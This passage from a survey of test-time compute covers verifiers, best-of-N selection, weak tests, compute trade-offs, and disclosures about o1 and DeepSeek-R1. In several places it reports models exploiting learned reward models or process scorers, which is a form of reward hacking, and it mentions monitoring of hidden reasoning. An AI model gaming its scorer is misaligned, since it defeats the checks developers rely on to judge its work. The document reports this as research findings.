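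The combined method keeps only the patches that the learned verifier ranks highest, then adds the verifier's score to the number of tests each patch passes. The score lies between 0 and 1, so it can only break ties. With 16 attempts at the patch, accuracy was 47.6%. Five more attempts raised it to 48.4%, while five more runs of the test-writing agent instead raised it to 49.3% and usually took less computation. When selection limits accuracy, improving the selector can be a better use of computation than adding candidates.

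Learned verifiers have since improved. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) trained one that raised the accuracy of a strong open model, Qwen3-Coder-Max, from 67.0% to 74.6% without running any tests at selection time. Verifiers trained on fewer than 5,000 attempts could make accuracy fall as the number of candidates grew, whereas those trained on more than 20,000 generally kept raising it. Training still relied on tests, because an attempt was labelled correct if it passed them.

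*SWE-World* (2026) presents a model that predicts a detailed test report before giving a verdict. Using it to choose among eight attempts raised accuracy from 55.0% to 68.2%, while two earlier learned verifiers, one of them from R2E-Gym, reached 59.4% and 59.6% on the same attempts. Writing out the expected results may help for the same reason that written critiques helped on maths. The verifier in *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) scores an agent's possible next actions before the agent takes one, and the system saves computation by using it only on steps that seem to need it.

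### Tests that pass wrong programs

Weak tests cause two separate problems. If a system uses them to select, it returns wrong programs. If researchers use them to grade, they count wrong programs as right, and the published score is too high. The table gives several measurements of the share of passing programs that are wrong:

| Benchmark | Wrong among passing programs | How researchers checked |
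|---|---|---|
| APPS | 60% | Reading one program for each of 50 problems |
| HumanEval | 30% | Same |
| CodeContests, before extra tests | 62% | Same |
| CodeContests, after extra tests | 4% | Same |
| LiveCodeBench | 1.9% | Running 216 programs on a contest site's full tests |
| SWE-bench Verified, three systems | 7.8% | Closer study of the patches |
| SWE-bench Verified, 30 top agents | 19.8% | Running 11,041 patches on stronger tests |

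The first four rows come from the AlphaCode project, which built CodeContests for training and testing. To strengthen the tests, the DeepMind team made small random changes to existing inputs, ran 30 correct human programs on each new input, and kept the input only if all 30 gave the same output. They also dropped problems that still had too few tests. The extra tests were less effective at catching slow programs, and 46% of the passing programs in the final set were either wrong or too slow for the contest's time limit. The LiveCodeBench figure comes from *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), which also cites another check that found 6.5% among 101 examples. The 7.8% figure comes from a study summarised in *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026).

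The rates are hard to compare because they depend on which programs the researchers looked at. AlphaCode's figures are for a weak model sampled up to a million times per problem, and a large sample gives wrong programs many chances to pass the tests. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect in older software that fixed bugs by trying many small edits. Wrong patches that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. When the software stopped at an early passing patch, searching a larger space of edits led it to find fewer correct repairs. One such system repaired the PHP programming language, and the patched version of PHP helped run the tests used to check it.

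*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) is the source of the last figure in the table. It had language models write plausible but wrong patches, then write tests that would catch them. One task was to change how Django, a web framework, passes a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test used only the password "secret". Twenty-five patches passed it without converting the password to text, so they would fail if the password were stored as a number. Under the stronger tests, the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped from first place to fifth.

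Some of the rejected patches may be correct, since a generated test can require details that weren't part of the task. The researchers looked for such tests and rewrote them, but language models made most of the judgments about which patches were equivalent. An earlier attempt to strengthen the same benchmark changed the tests for only 10 of the 500 problems and lowered the top score by one point, so the true rate is uncertain.

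Tests can also reject correct programs. *CodeContests+* (2025) reports that many tests in CodeContests were faulty, and that a cleaner set of tests, a quarter of the size, classified human submissions more accurately. Wrong acceptances and wrong rejections both carry over to any verifier that learns from test results. Toshniwal and colleagues think this is partly why their trained selector helped less on programs than on maths. With eight LiveCodeBench solutions per problem from their 8-billion-parameter model, the selector raised accuracy only from 55.8% to 56.5%, while perfect selection would have reached 67.0%.

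### Proof checkers

A proof checker such as Lean removes the problem of untested cases, because a proof whose steps all follow Lean's rules establishes a statement for every case it covers, whereas a test checks a program on only one input. The system can therefore return the first proof that Lean accepts, without ranking candidates.

In the 2026 LeanPRM project, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues asked Claude models for a single attempt at each of about 17,800 theorems. The attempts they kept included 6,370 proofs that Lean accepted. To check the labels, they had another model read 99 proofs from the pool without seeing Lean's verdicts. It disputed 1 of the 52 labelled correct, but found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect. Lean's acceptance is therefore much stronger evidence that a proof is correct than its rejection is that a proof is wrong. The counts are approximate because the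 judge was a language model.

Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to decide whether that statement means what people intended. For example, if a programmer requires only that a sorting program's output be in increasing order, Lean will accept a correctness proof for a program that always returns an empty list. The requirement should also say that the output contains the same items as the input. Lean can also accept a proof of a meaningless theorem if the theorem's assumptions can never all be true, since anything follows from them. In LeanPRM, a second model checked whether the English version of each accepted proof stated the same mathematics as the formal one, and the researchers discarded the attempt if the two disagreed or the theorem was badly posed. That review depends on a language model's judgment, which Lean cannot check.

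## Measurements of inference compute against training compute

Developers use training compute once, but they use test-time compute on every question. Comparing the two requires an exchange rate, which is how much of one replaces a given amount of the other at the same performance. Cobbe and colleagues implied such a rate by equating their verifier's gain to a 30-fold increase in model size, and the WebGPT researchers did something similar by working out an efficient N for each model size. Other studies have measured the trade-off over a much wider range.

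### A rate measured on a board game

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex, in which two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. The networks varied in size and training time, and the boards ranged from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. Jones trained them with AlphaZero, in which a program learns by playing against itself. Besides the network, the program uses a tree search to look ahead from the current position, and the number of nodes in the tree sets the test-time compute for each move.

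All the networks trained with 64-node searches. Jones then took networks saved at many points during training on the 9 × 9 board, had them play with searches of 1 to 512 nodes, and found the least test-time compute needed to reach a given playing strength at each level of training compute. The trade-off was a straight line on logarithmic scales. Each tenfold increase in training compute cut the test-time compute needed by a factor of about 15, until the search was down to a single node.

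Jones had expected improving play to take much less compute at test time than in training, and explained the result by noting that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in every position. The rate alone doesn't determine which uses less compute overall, because that depends on how many moves the program will make.

Jones also noticed that a player with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of the time. The odds are the same in a simple game where each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute and the highest number wins, which amounts to best-of-N with a perfect verifier. Jones said this agreement could be a coincidence.

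Hex is an unusually easy case because training a nearly perfect 9 × 9 player took less than three hours on one graphics card, and the winner can be determined from the rules. For most questions put to language models, there are no comparable rules for checking the answer.

### Best-of-N, beam search and revision on MATH

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Parameters* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) studied the tradeoff between inference and training compute on 500 MATH problems with a version of Google's PaLM 2. Accuracy stayed below 50% throughout, and current models score far higher. The paper compared best-of-N with beam search and revision, using the same compute for each.

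Beam search uses a PRM to choose among partial solutions. Take the kennel problem again, with three German Shepherds that eat 5 kilograms a day each and two Bulldogs that eat 3. Suppose the generator proposes four steps at a time and the system keeps the best two. The scores are made up:

| Solution so far | Proposed next step | PRM score | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | Shepherds eat 3 × 5 = 15 a day | 0.9 | Yes |
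| (nothing) | Bulldogs eat 2 × 3 = 6 a day | 0.8 | Yes |
| (nothing) | Shepherds eat 5 × 7 = 35 a week | 0.2 | No |
| (nothing) | The dogs eat 5 + 3 = 8 a day | 0.1 | No |
| Shepherds 15 a day | Bulldogs eat 2 × 3 = 6 a day | 0.9 | Yes |
| Shepherds 15 a day | The dogs eat 15 × 7 = 105 a week | 0.1 | No |
| Bulldogs 6 a day | Shepherds eat 3 × 5 = 15 a day | 0.9 | Yes |
| Bulldogs 6 a day | Shepherds eat 5 a day | 0.2 | No |

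The process repeats until there are four finished solutions, and a vote weighted by the PRM's scores determines the answer. Beam search takes about as much generation as best-of-4 because the generator writes four versions of each step. A mistake wastes one step instead of a whole solution, but any flaw in the PRM affects the result repeatedly because its scores guide the selection at every step.

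In experiments by Snell and colleagues, beam search beat best-of-N with small compute budgets and fell behind with large ones. Some of the solutions it found were padded with repetitive steps, and others were only one or two steps long, which suggests that the search had found text that the process reward model scored too highly. The researchers also tried generating a few steps ahead before scoring each step, but this generally did worse than the other methods for the same compute.

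The best method depended on how hard the problem was. The problems were sorted into five equal groups by how often the model solved them in 2,048 tries. On the two easiest groups, beam search got worse as the budget rose from 4 to 256 samples, while best-of-N did not. On the third and fourth groups, beam search was consistently better than best-of-N. No method made much progress on the hardest group.

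The revision model was trained to write a new answer after reading its earlier ones, using examples with up to four wrong answers followed by a right one. It turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones, so a verifier or a vote still had to choose among all the answers in the sequence. With this selection step, revising in sequence did slightly better than sampling separately. A single sequence of revisions worked best on easy problems, and a mixture of separate attempts and revisions worked best on hard ones.

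Choosing the best setting for each difficulty group nearly matched best-of-N with a quarter of the compute in some cases (16 samples against 64 for search). But estimating a problem's difficulty took 2,048 samples, 32 times as many as best-of-N used. Snell and colleagues say they did not count this compute. The fourfold saving therefore assumes that difficulty can be estimated accurately without using any compute.

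### Replacing a larger model

The same paper asks whether a developer should spend extra compute on a model with about 14 times as many parameters or on more test-time compute for the small one. The larger model needs 14 times the compute in training and 14 times the compute for every word it writes. Giving the small model the same total leaves it a test-time budget of

14 + 1.5 × 13 / R

times its usual one, where R is the number of tokens the model will generate in use divided by the number in its pretraining data. The 1.5 comes from the formulas for compute per token, which are 6 × parameters in pretraining and 4 × parameters in use, half of the latter for the verifier. The three values of R in the study give these budgets:

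| R | Typical setting | Small model's test-time budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | A model that generates training data for its successor | about 258 times |
| 0.40 | In between | about 63 times |
| 11 | A product with many users | about 16 times |

A heavily used model gets a smaller budget per question because the training compute saved is spread over more questions. The small model did best when the budget was large and the problems were easy. At R = 0.08, its accuracy on easy problems was about a fifth higher than the larger model's, in relative terms. At R = 11, its accuracy on hard problems was 37% lower with revision and 53% lower with search. No budget in the study helped the small model much on problems it almost never solved.

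The comparison favours the small model in two ways. The larger model gave only one answer per question, although it could also have used best-of-N, and the small model's settings came from difficulty groups based on the answer key. The study therefore shows that a small model with extra test-time compute can beat a larger model without it, but not how a developer should divide a budget between training and inference. Snell and colleagues report that two other groups have reproduced their main findings with open models.

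### Coverage over thousands of samples

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured coverage with up to 10,000 samples per problem. On most tasks it closely followed a formula with two fitted constants, a and b:

coverage ≈ exp(a × N^b).

Pythia-160M, a tiny model, solved 0.27% of MATH problems per try and 57% within 10,000 tries. Gemma-2B went from 0.02% to 7.1% on programming contest problems. None of the eight Pythia models solved any of the contest problems in 10,000 tries, probably because they had seen little code in training. Their results therefore give no exchange rate between training and inference compute on that task.

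The researchers also compared the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 at equal compute. The smaller model, with more samples, had higher coverage on GSM8K, MATH and formal proofs. The larger model almost always had higher coverage on programming contests.

High coverage was much less useful without a good way to choose among the samples. On MATH, using a hundred times as much compute to draw 10,000 samples instead of 100 raised the 8-billion-parameter model's coverage from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the best accuracy from majority voting or a reward model rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

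That test used a general reward model, so a verifier trained on maths would probably have done better. Brown and colleagues also checked whether correct answers came with sound reasoning that a verifier could detect. They read 105 GSM8K solutions that reached the right answer and found sound reasoning in over 90% of them, even on problems the model rarely solved.

A price comparison in the paper has the same weakness. On 300 software bugs, five attempts per bug by the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2 fixed 29.6% for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per bug by Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 26.7% for $51. But the 29.6% is coverage, the share of bugs fixed by at least one attempt, so a customer would still need a way to choose among the five patches.

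### Scaling with and without a verifier

Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, ask whether a model can learn to use a large test-time budget well by imitation alone. Verifier-free methods train the model on examples of correct solutions, which may include long ones with false starts. In verifier-based methods, developers score the model's own attempts for correctness and use the scores for training or for choosing answers.

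The proof uses a score that rewards both accuracy and speed. The model has a budget of H tokens and earns one point for each token from the moment it reaches a correct solution. With H = 1,000, a solution that arrives after 300 tokens earns about 700 points, and one that never arrives earns nothing. Let n be the number of training examples. In the worst case, any verifier-free method falls short of the best nearby model by at least something proportional to H/√n, while a simple verifier-based method falls short by at most something proportional to H/n. If n grows in proportion to H, the first bound grows like √H and the second stays constant, so quadrupling both the token budget and the data would double the first bound.

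Two conditions have to hold. First, the original model's correct solutions must vary a lot in length, because a model trained to imitate solutions of 200 and 900 tokens learns to produce both, while a model trained on scores can learn that the shorter one is better. Second, a fixed share of the original model's attempts must score well above its average, so that training has better attempts to learn from. On MATH, roughly a quarter of the Llama models' correct solutions scored that high.

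The experiments used Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. They compared verifier-free models, which learned by imitation to write a series of wrong attempts followed by a right one, with best-of-N using a verifier trained on final answers. Best-of-N matched the accuracy of the verifier-free models with an eighth of the test-time tokens, or with a sixth of the training data. The verifier-free models scored about 2 points higher on problems where the solutions varied little, as the theory predicts, and 2.6 and 4.7 points lower on the groups where they varied more.

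Setlur and colleagues count reinforcement learning against an answer key as verifier-based, even though it involves no trained verifier. Their theorem therefore supports using some signal of correctness, but does little to establish whether that signal should come from a trained model or be present at test time. They also measured compute in output tokens, so a verifier that only reads solutions adds almost nothing to the measured total.

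### Counting the cost of verification

Verification can easily take more compute than generation. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, studied verifiers that write critiques. If a system generates S solutions and V critiques of each, and a critique is λ times as long as a solution, the total in units of one solution is

C = S × (1 + λV).

When critiques are twice as long as solutions, generating 32 solutions and 32 critiques of each takes as much compute as generating 2,080 solutions. A majority vote over the same 32 solutions takes only the compute to generate those 32.

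The ranking of voting and verifiers depends on whether they are compared by number of solutions or by compute. On MATH problems, with Llama-3.1-8B as both generator and verifier, the verifier needed only a quarter as many solutions as voting to reach the same accuracy. At equal compute, voting was more accurate at small budgets, and the verifier needed eight times as much compute to match it. Voting stopped improving at about 128 solutions, so the verifier was worth using only with larger compute budgets. It eventually beat the best voting result by 3.8%, using 128 times the compute. The verifier helped most on the hardest problems.

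Singhi and colleagues also fitted a rule for dividing a growing budget between solutions and critiques. On a logarithmic scale, the best number of solutions rises about 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the best number of critiques per solution. With the exponents Iyengar takes from their work (0.57 for solutions and 0.39 for critiques), a budget 16 times larger should be used for about five times as many solutions and three times as many critiques per solution.

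A verifier that reads a solution and returns a score uses much less compute. Snell and colleagues count it as doubling the compute for each sample. In other settings, even one reading takes a lot of compute. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) looks at questions about videos, where the verifier has to process the video again and read all the candidates, while a vote only has to count the answers. The paper therefore treats voting as adding almost no compute once the samples exist.

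The benefit of more verification is also limited. In *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026) had two open models judge 128 of their own answers to each problem and measured the compute in dollars. They separate ranking errors into variance, which comes from inconsistent judgments, and bias, which comes from mistakes the judge keeps repeating. Averaging more judgments removes only the variance, as with Iyengar's repeated judge calls.

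Variance fell as the budget grew, while bias fell a little and then levelled off. The researchers estimate by extrapolation that bias makes up 91% to 99% of the remaining error. Their method, which scores random groups of four answers together, beat the best earlier method by 2 to 7 points on maths and puzzles but made little difference to peak accuracy on code. On average it scored 14.3 points below coverage. The models judged their own work without special training, so a separately trained verifier might have a different bias.

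The strongest models could still score much higher with several attempts than with one. On Terminal-Bench 4, which tests agents that work through a computer's command line, Buvanesh and colleagues report that five attempts instead of one would add 13.0 points for GPT-6 Astra and 20.9 for Claude Fable 5.1, if the system could always recognise a success.

### Adaptive budgets

Giving every question the same number of samples wastes some of them. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out a simple rule for doing better. If a model solves a question with probability p per try and has already had k tries, one more adds

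p × (1 − p)^k

to the chance of success. The system gives each new sample to the question where this number is largest. Take three questions with p = 0.5, 0.1 and 0.001, and 15 samples. Five each would solve 1.38 questions on average. The rule gives 4 samples to the first question, 11 to the second and none to the third, and solves 1.62. Much of the gain comes from giving up on the hopeless question.

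The example assumes that the system knows p and can recognise a correct answer. In practice it has to estimate p from something it can observe. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) uses the disagreement among a question's first few answers, and moves samples between questions while keeping the total fixed. Its method beat an equal split on average, mostly at small budgets of about four to eight samples per question.

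*Give Up to Get More* (2026) gives a rough test for when it is worth giving some questions more attempts than others, based on the average number of attempts per question multiplied by the accuracy of a single attempt. With 16 attempts on average, the best rule captured at least half of the possible gain when this product was 4 or more, and at most 13% when it was 1.5 or less. At that average, an accuracy of 25% gives a product of 4, and an accuracy of 9% gives 1.4. If a model rarely succeeds, a few attempts provide little information about which questions should get more.

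A system can also adapt the number of calls to each problem without a verifier. In Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026), *Test-Time Scaling of Divergent-Convergent Reasoning*, a model writes several solutions, then reviews them in eight separate calls, each of which gives a reconciled answer. The system stops if all eight answers agree and otherwise starts another round. On the AIME 2024 contest, this method scored 93.3% with an average of 36 calls per problem, against 88.1% for a fixed 50 calls, and the results for 2025 were similar. The contest has only 30 problems, and the comparison counts calls rather than compute, although a call that reads many solutions takes more compute than one that reads a short question.

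Other researchers limit verifier calls instead of generation. Qu (2026), in *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure*, first discards proposed steps that break simple rules, such as using an undefined symbol. A small model then ranks the rest, and the verifier checks more of them where the ranking is uncertain. On MATH this gave higher accuracy than best-of-N, voting or beam search with 44% fewer verifier calls. Xue, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling via Budgeted Multi-Attribute Verification*, use several verifiers that need different amounts of compute and check different things, such as the numbers and the logic. An answer has to pass every check, so if it fails one that needs little compute, the more compute-intensive checks can be skipped.

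### Parallel samples and one long chain

A model can use the same number of tokens to generate many short solutions or one long one. Total compute is roughly n × L, where n is the number of samples and L is their length. According to *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026), the best balance depends on how the samples are used. More samples keep helping when a verifier can recognise a correct answer, but when the system takes a vote, they help only until the most common answer has settled, and after that they can make the result worse.

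The evidence is mixed on whether it is better to write answers in sequence or sample them separately. Snell and colleagues found a small advantage for writing them in sequence. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that separate samples with a majority vote did better for three reasoning models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, on AIME 2025. One possible reason is that reasoning models already revise their work within a single answer, so another round of revision adds less than it did for PaLM 2.

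Setlur and colleagues took published results for s1, a model trained to imitate long chains of thought, with its thinking extended to a set length. They compared these with best-of-N using a trained verifier, over solutions of about 500 tokens for MATH and 1,000 for AIME. With the same number of tokens, best-of-N was more accurate. A model trained with reinforcement learning, rather than by imitation, might use a long chain better. *Parallel-Probe* (2026) found that the accuracy of two small models depended heavily on the balance between the number of chains and their length, so using more tokens in total could lower accuracy.

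Equal tokens are not quite equal compute, because a model does more work per token as its text gets longer. Brown and colleagues approximate the arithmetic for one token as

2 × (parameters + 2 × layers × width × tokens so far),

where layers and width describe the size of the network. For Llama-3-8B, with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, one chain of 32,000 tokens takes about 1.5 times as much arithmetic as 32 chains of 1,000.

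The difference in waiting time is much larger, because separate samples can run at the same time, while each token of a long chain can be generated only after the one before it. With enough hardware, the 32 short chains would finish in roughly a thirty-second of the time. Both approaches fill about the same amount of memory by the end, since the computer stores data for every token, but the long chain occupies it for far longer.

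### Why the rates do not transfer

Jones's 10-to-15 rate came from one game on one size of board, and nothing in the later studies suggests that it holds elsewhere. The ranking of a small and a large Llama model reversed between school maths and programming contests. Snell and colleagues found that whether to spend compute on training or inference depended on how difficult the problems were and how much people would use the model. Difficulty also depends on the model. Extra samples were useless on problems that were hopeless for PaLM 2, but the same problems may be so easy for a current model that extra samples hardly matter.

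The gain from more samples depends as much on the selector as on the task. Voting is a strong baseline in maths, but it hardly improved with more samples in *FineVerify* (2026), where agents search the web for obscure facts, because many wrong answers looked plausible. Results kept improving up to 16 samples with a verifier that checked each part of the question separately.

Iyengar tested several rules of thumb on seven benchmarks, including "use the strongest model" and Singhi and colleagues' rule for dividing the budget. Each rule scored at least 2.5 points below the best choice in hindsight on at least one benchmark. A method that first measured the generator and verifier on a small set of labelled problems came within 0.8 points of the best choice on all seven, so for a new task, a small trial is a better guide than a published exchange rate.

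### What equal compute leaves out

Iyengar's work also shows how much the comparison depends on the unit. Its formula multiplies a sample's length by the model's parameter count raised to a power, which is 1 for raw compute, about 0.7 for typical prices, about 0.5 for waiting time and 0 for a flat price per token. With these powers, a sample from a 70-billion-parameter model counts for 8.8, 4.6, 3.0 or 1 times as much, respectively, as an equally long one from an 8-billion-parameter model. The small model can therefore compare favourably on compute but unfavourably on waiting time.

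Savings in tokens and in time can also differ. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) describes a method that writes one solution, finds a promising point in it and branches from there. The method matched the accuracy of fully separate samples with 7% to 30% fewer tokens and 38% to 57% less running time. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) penalizes generation and waiting separately when deciding how much to sample, but has so far been tested only in simulations.

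Token counts omit the memory that a separate verifier needs for its parameters. They also omit web search fees, which *FineVerify* includes in its totals. But a server can process many samples of one question together and store the shared question once, so Brown and colleagues expect repeated sampling to cost less than the same number of separate chat requests. *Selecting or Solving?* gives no efficiency figures because its researchers accessed their verifiers through commercial services whose hardware they couldn't see, so any ratio would have reflected the hardware as much as the method.

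## What released reasoning systems disclose

The exchange rates between training and test-time compute come from experiments whose designers disclosed the generator, verifier and budget. Companies that sell reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, disclose much less. They report benchmark scores and sometimes briefly describe how a system picked the answers that were scored. A few of these descriptions mention a trained scorer. A few developers, mostly of open models, describe their training in detail.

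### OpenAI's o1

*Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the post in which OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, plots the model's accuracy on the AIME maths contest against compute on a logarithmic scale. Accuracy rises with the compute used for reinforcement learning in one graph and with the compute used at test time in the other. Both graphs count a single answer per problem, so the second shows the benefit of thinking for longer, without any selection among samples. OpenAI gave no figure for either amount of compute.

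The post also has scores for three ways of answering the 30 problems of the 2024 contest:

| | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| Most common answer among 64 samples | 13.4% | 56.7% | 83.3% |
| Best of 1,000 samples, by a learned scoring function | not given | not given | 93% |

Reranking removed more than half of the errors that remained after voting, a larger share than the trained verifiers removed in the GSM8K experiments. However, that amounts to about three problems out of 30, and OpenAI changed both the selector and the number of samples. Voting usually gains little beyond the first hundred samples, so most of the improvement probably came from the scorer. A vote over the same 1,000 samples would have separated the two effects.

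Voting over 64 samples raised o1's score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, only from 77.3% to 78.0%, and slightly lowered its score on the biology questions. OpenAI published a reranked score only for contest maths, where selection tends to work well.

### What OpenAI left out

OpenAI disclosed that large-scale reinforcement learning taught o1 to use its chain of thought, but little else about the training. Its post does not specify whether the reward came from an answer key, running programs, a trained verifier or a mixture. It also does not specify whether the learned scoring function judged final answers, separate steps or both, or whether ordinary ChatGPT users ever received a reranked answer.

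OpenAI hid o1's raw chain of thought and showed users a summary instead. Its reasons included user experience, competitive advantage and the wish to monitor reasoning that training had not cleaned up. Outsiders therefore could not search o1's full reasoning for clues to how OpenAI had trained it.

Outsiders guessed at how o1 worked. Rush and Ritter put the word "speculations" in their title. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) divides its road map for reproducing o1 into four parts: a well-prepared starting model, a reward, a search procedure and reinforcement learning. Sequoia Capital, introducing its interview with o1's builders, called the model a merger of language models with AlphaGo-style learning. These readings were reasonable in late 2024, and a trained scorer would fit into any of them, but OpenAI's post on o1 does not mention search during training.

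Two years later, OpenAI has disclosed little more. The training section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one general paragraph on reasoning, where OpenAI says that models learn through reinforcement learning to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. The o1 post made the same points in nearly the same words. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI says it changed its grading during reinforcement learning to improve the model's alignment, but does not explain what does the grading.

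### From choosing an answer to training on it

DeepSeek published a much fuller account in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The training algorithm it describes shows how a score that could be used to choose among answers can instead be used to update the generator.

For each question the model writes 16 answers. A program gives each answer i a reward r(i), and the algorithm compares that reward with the rest of the group:

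A(i) = (r(i) − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

Training then makes answers with a positive A more likely and answers with a negative A less likely, while a penalty keeps the model from changing too much in one step. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn a reward of 1, and the other 12 earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an A of 1.73 and each wrong one has an A of −0.58. Best-of-16 with the same rewards would return one of the four right answers without changing the model, so the system would have to write 16 answers again for the next question.

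If all 16 answers are wrong, every reward equals the average and the group provides no signal. Coverage therefore limits this kind of training just as it limits best-of-N. But a model that improves on problems it sometimes solves may begin to solve others it never solved before, which selection alone cannot achieve.

DeepSeek ran 10,400 training steps with 32 questions per step and 16 answers per question, or about 5.3 million answers in total. The limit on answer length rose from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens during training.

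### What DeepSeek tried and dropped

DeepSeek trained the first model, R1-Zero, from a base model, without the usual stage of imitating worked examples. The model earned rewards for maths answers that matched known ones, for contest programs that passed tests, and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. No trained verifier judged the reasoning. During training, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% and the answers grew steadily longer.

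The finished R1, which had further training on examples and preferences, scored 79.8% with one sample, against 79.2% for o1 in DeepSeek's comparison. This shows that a developer could match o1 on this test without a trained verifier for reasoning, but not whether OpenAI used one.

The DeepSeek team said it avoided trained reward models on reasoning tasks because the generator learns to exploit them during long reinforcement learning, and because retraining them to keep up takes compute and complicates the rest of the pipeline. When the team tried PRMs, it also found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning. Judging whether an intermediate step is right was hard too, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels do not scale.

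The other failed attempt was Monte Carlo tree search, which AlphaGo used to explore possible moves. The model divided its answers into marked steps, and a value model, which estimates how promising a partial answer is, guided the search. The resulting answers then trained both models for another round. A language model can continue a text in far more ways than a player can move in a board game, so DeepSeek capped the number of branches at each point, but the search could then get stuck on mediocre lines of reasoning. The value model was also hard to make precise enough, and every step of the search depended on it.

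The team reported these failures without figures and warned readers not to conclude that the methods cannot work. Its verdict on PRMs concerns training only. The team said that PRMs do well at reranking finished answers or guiding a search, which are the uses measured in the experiments on step labels.

R1's training used learned reward models for requests that no rule can grade. One scored helpfulness and was trained on 66,000 pairs of answers that another DeepSeek model had compared. Another scored safety. DeepSeek used them only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because more training on the preference score could lead the model to exploit it.

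*DeepSeek-R1* lists a reliable verifier as one of three keys to its results, along with hard questions and enough compute. It uses "verifier" to mean either a rule that checks the answer or a language model that compares the answer with the known one. Neither has to judge whether a solution is right without being given the correct answer.

Majority voting still raised the finished R1 model's score on AIME 2024 from 79.8% to 86.7%. At least one of 64 samples was right on 90.0% of the problems, so a perfect verifier choosing among those samples could have solved only one more of the 30 problems than majority voting did.

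### Expensive answers as training data

Training on scored answers could also make use of searches that are too expensive to sell. Suppose a system needs a thousand samples and a good verifier to solve a problem. Few customers would pay for that, but the developer can run the search once and train a model to write the solution at the first attempt. Similar questions may then need only one sample. The improved model can generate samples for another expensive search, which reaches harder problems, and the cycle can repeat. Of the uses Snell and colleagues compared, generating training data left the small model the largest budget per question.

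The first half of the argument has good support. DeepSeek trained smaller open models on 800,000 samples generated with R1, and tested them on AIME 2024:

| Model | One sample | Majority vote of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters, own reinforcement learning only | 47.0% | 60.0% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion, trained on R1's answers | 28.9% | 52.7% |
| Qwen, 7 billion, trained on R1's answers | 55.5% | 83.3% |
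| Qwen, 32 billion, trained on R1's answers | 72.6% | 83.3% |

The 32-billion-parameter model trained to imitate R1 did far better than one of the same size trained directly with large-scale reinforcement learning. With a vote over 64 samples, even the 7-billion-parameter model scored higher than R1 did with a single sample.

But R1 generated those answers as long chains of thought, without tree search. The table shows that small models can learn from compute-heavy reasoning, but not whether adding search would have produced better training examples. The repeating cycle in the second half of the argument is very close to what DeepSeek tried with tree search and could not scale. The method also needs a way to recognise good solutions, because any wrong solution that passes the filter becomes a training example too.

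A developer could use heavy best-of-N selection to prepare training data and then release a model that generates a single answer per prompt, so the selection would not be visible in the product.

### OpenAI's contest systems

The clearest public record of a developer moving away from selection comes from programming contests. In 2024 OpenAI entered o1-ioi, a version of o1 with extra reinforcement learning on programming, in the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students. Contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem and keep their best score on each subtask. OpenAI's paper *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how the system chose its submissions.

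The model sampled 10,000 programs for each subtask. It also wrote code to generate random test inputs and code to check that those inputs obeyed the subtask's limits. The system kept an input if at least 75% of the checks accepted it. It then clustered programs that gave identical outputs on all 256 inputs, much as AlphaCode did. A learned function scored each program, with penalties for errors on the generated inputs and for failing the public examples.

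A cluster's score was the average of its members' scores, minus a penalty for each submission already made from it. The penalty spread the 50 submissions over different ideas. OpenAI chose the penalty sizes by random search on earlier years' contests.

The system scored 213 points out of 600, around the middle of the field. Fifty programs picked at random would have averaged 156. If the rules had allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, the score would have been 362, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. Selection therefore gained 57 of the 206 points between picking at random and submitting nearly everything.

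OpenAI also simulated contests on Codeforces, where a rating measures how strong a competitor is:

| System | Rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | 11th |
| o1 | 1,673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi | 1,807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, discarding programs that fail the public examples | 2,092 | 96th |
| o1-ioi with the full selection strategy | 2,214 | 98th |
| o3, early version | 2,724 | 99.8th |

The simplest selection step, discarding programs that failed the public examples, added 285 points. Clustering, generated tests and the learned scorer together added another 122.

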